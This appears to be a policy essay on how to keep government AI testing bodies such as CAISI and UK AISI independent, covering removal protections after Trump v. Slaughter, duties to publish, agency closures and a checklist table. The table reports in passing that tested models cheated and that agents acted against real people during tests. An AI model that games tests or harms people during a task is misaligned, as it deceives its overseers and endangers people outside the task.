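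In Carpenter's account, people may admire an agency for its results, technical skill, moral commitment or fair procedures, and these parts of its reputation can conflict. AIDS patients in the 1980s could accept that FDA scientists were careful and still think it cruel to make dying people wait.

A respected agency is politically risky to overrule. In 2011 the US health secretary publicly overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. She had the legal power to do so, but scientists protested, and in 2013 a federal judge called her decision political and reversed it. If the FDA had kept its view private, she would have faced much less pressure to justify her decision.

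A new AI testing body can't rely on this reputation, and it will struggle to build its own if it isn't allowed to publish. Specialists respect CAISI, but few voters could name a danger it has found. The longer it goes without publishing reports, the easier it is for the next official to silence it.

A testing body may also distort its findings to protect its reputation, by hiding its mistakes or exaggerating a danger to look vigilant. It should therefore get credit for publishing corrections as well as for finding dangers.

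### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

Until 2026, the US Congress could protect the leaders of some agencies from dismissal. By law, the president could remove a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners anyway, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

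In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an FTC member's protection from being fired by the president violated the constitutional separation of powers. The FTC makes rules, enforces them and sues companies. The court considered these to be executive powers, which the president must control. It ruled 6 to 3 and overruled a precedent from 1935, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

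The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate 5 to 4 decision on the same day. Congress probably can't use that exception for AI. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the court said Congress may not give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy.

The decision leaves more room for a body that only tests and reports. The court said not every office Congress creates has executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, reads this passage as suggesting that courts may analyze agencies with more limited functions differently.

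The United States may therefore have to choose between a tester that can block a release and one whose leader the president can't fire. The president will almost certainly be able to dismiss the head of a body with approval power. Congress has a better argument for protecting the head of a body that only investigates and publishes, especially if that body works for Congress. But the court has not ruled on such a body, and CAISI would be a poor test case because it belongs to a cabinet department.

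Congress also has to consider what happens if the protection is later struck down. The court noted that in earlier cases it had removed the invalid protection and kept the rest of the law. Congress might therefore create a powerful tester meant to be independent and end up with one the president fully controls. It could prevent this by writing into the law that some of the body's powers move elsewhere if the body loses its protection.

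Most testers are ordinary employees, so civil service rules may matter more to them than the rules for the director. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal it was notable that the court mentioned no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents support them. If those protections weakened too, a president could remove testers who refused to change a finding.

### Which protections are worth having

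CAISI would benefit from a law that establishes it and lists its duties. Transformer argues that this would help insulate it from politics and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish it. But a government can weaken an agency without closing it. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has its own statute and is much larger than CAISI. Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* describes two years of layoffs, resignations and political attacks there, during which the Senate confirmed no director. Many of the infrastructure companies that used to work with CISA no longer trust it to help them.

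A fixed term for the director is still legal in the United States, but after *Slaughter* it does little to protect the director from dismissal if the agency has executive power. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his.

A board with several members used to slow a president's control over an agency. If one of five seats came open each year, a new president needed three years to appoint a majority. Now a president can replace the whole board of a body like the FTC in a day. A board could still help if dissenting members can publish their opinions, but five people should not have to vote on every test result when a launch is days away. It makes more sense for the board to approve the testing methods and choose the director.

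A duty to publish is probably the most valuable protection. The law could require a short notice on a fixed date for every model tested, giving the version, the dates, the kind of access, the subjects tested and whether any result passed a threshold. Details of attacks would go into a classified annex for Congress. Because the date is fixed, outsiders would know something had gone wrong if a notice didn't appear. At present they can't tell what CAISI's silence means.

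The testing body could still obey such a law by publishing something useless. An inspector with access to the full record can check whether the public version is fair. In the United States, the inspector should not depend on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from the inside, without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. GAO works for Congress, so the president can't simply fire its head.

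Britain could model its AI tester on its Office for Budget Responsibility, a small body that publishes economic forecasts. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office, which had offered to prepare one. The missing forecast added to investors' worries about the cuts. No market would react as the bond market did if a government hid an AI test, so AI testers need a legal duty to publish even more than the office does.

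### Are small bodies easier to close?

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found that 148 of the 175 US federal organisations it studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62 percent of the agencies it studied, all created after 1946, had ended by 1997.

Kaufman's organisations had about a 0.3 percent chance of ending each year, while Lewis's agencies had a chance of a little under 5 percent, or about 17 percent over a four-year presidential term, assuming the government created them at a steady rate and their risk never changed. Many of Kaufman's organisations were already old in 1923, so they had survived the years in which new agencies often fail. CAISI, founded in 2023, is more like the agencies Lewis studied.

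Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be abolished when opponents of the politicians who created them came to power. He later found that agencies with more insulation from the president lasted longer, perhaps partly because Congress insulates the agencies it cares about most. We can't tell from either result how much an agency's size matters.

The best-known small technical body to be closed is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science. Congress created it by statute, with a board split evenly between the two parties. It had fewer than 200 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped its funding, and it closed in September 1995, although Congress never repealed the statute.

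The same Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years but did not close it. GAO was many times larger than the Office of Technology Assessment, which fits the idea that small bodies are easier to end. But GAO was also more than 70 years old, and its audits were useful to both parties, while critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its studies arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Congress also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995, although it was 108 years old and had several members who were protected from removal without cause.

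Small bodies probably face some added risk of closure, because few people lose a job or a contract when one closes. But these studies count closures, which somebody at least has to defend in public. CAISI's main problem in 2026 was that the government kept it open while limiting what it could say.

### Forecasters with different masters

Krause and Douglas (2005), in *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance*, asked whether political independence improves an agency's technical work. They compared US government forecasts of the economy and the federal budget from agencies that differ in how closely elected leaders control them. These agencies included the president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office, which answer to different elected leaders.

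Krause and Douglas did not find that the more insulated agencies made consistently better forecasts, which suggests that independence is not essential. They attribute this to reputation, since every forecaster wants other experts to take its numbers seriously, whoever it answers to.

This is only somewhat encouraging for testers inside a government department. Anyone can compare a published forecast with what the economy did a year later, and rival forecasters are eager to point out mistakes. But if CAISI reports privately that a model is safe, outsiders can't check the claim, and a missed danger may not show up for years. Krause and Douglas also inferred the effect of reputation from finding no difference between agencies, rather than comparing agencies with good and bad reputations.

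A government could have AI testers write down predictions before a launch, as forecasters do. They might predict how soon outsiders will find a universal jailbreak, or how a model will score when a second team tests it with more time. Publishing the predictions a few months later would reveal little that helps an attacker, and it would give testers a public track record to defend.

### A checklist for judging a testing body

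Someone outside government can learn a lot about a testing body without seeing its secret results. The table applies nine questions to CAISI and UK AISI as of early November 2026.

| Question | CAISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can politicians remove its head at will? | Yes; they removed one after four days | No special legal protection |
| Could the government close it without a new law? | Yes | Yes |
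| Can it publish without political permission? | Apparently not since June | It publishes often, but no law guarantees this |
| Has it published findings that embarrassed a developer or itself? | Its prominent 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek suited the government | Yes, on cheating by every model it tested and on agents that acted against real people during its own tests |
| Can a developer refuse to show it a model? | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic reportedly did in September |
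| How secure is its money? | Congress decides each year | The government has promised more, over an unstated period |
| Who would defend it? | OpenAI and some members of Congress | Regulators and security agencies that use its work |
| Does an independent inspector regularly see its full results? | None known | None known |
| Does another team retest its models to look for missed dangers? | No regular programme known | No regular programme known |

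The fourth question is the most informative, because past behaviour is harder to fake than a promise of independence. Counting the reports a body publishes is a poor substitute, because it can publish one every week without upsetting anyone powerful.

UK AISI has a better record than CAISI of publishing findings and working with allies, but it has little more legal protection. A new minister could stop its reports without asking Parliament. CAISI's weaknesses also result partly from choices that a new administration could reverse in a week.

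CAISI could start by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with dates and the type of access it had. This would reveal no secrets about hacking or weapons. Britain should put UK AISI's freedom to publish into law while the government still finds its reports useful, because ministers will have less reason to support such a law just after an embarrassing report.
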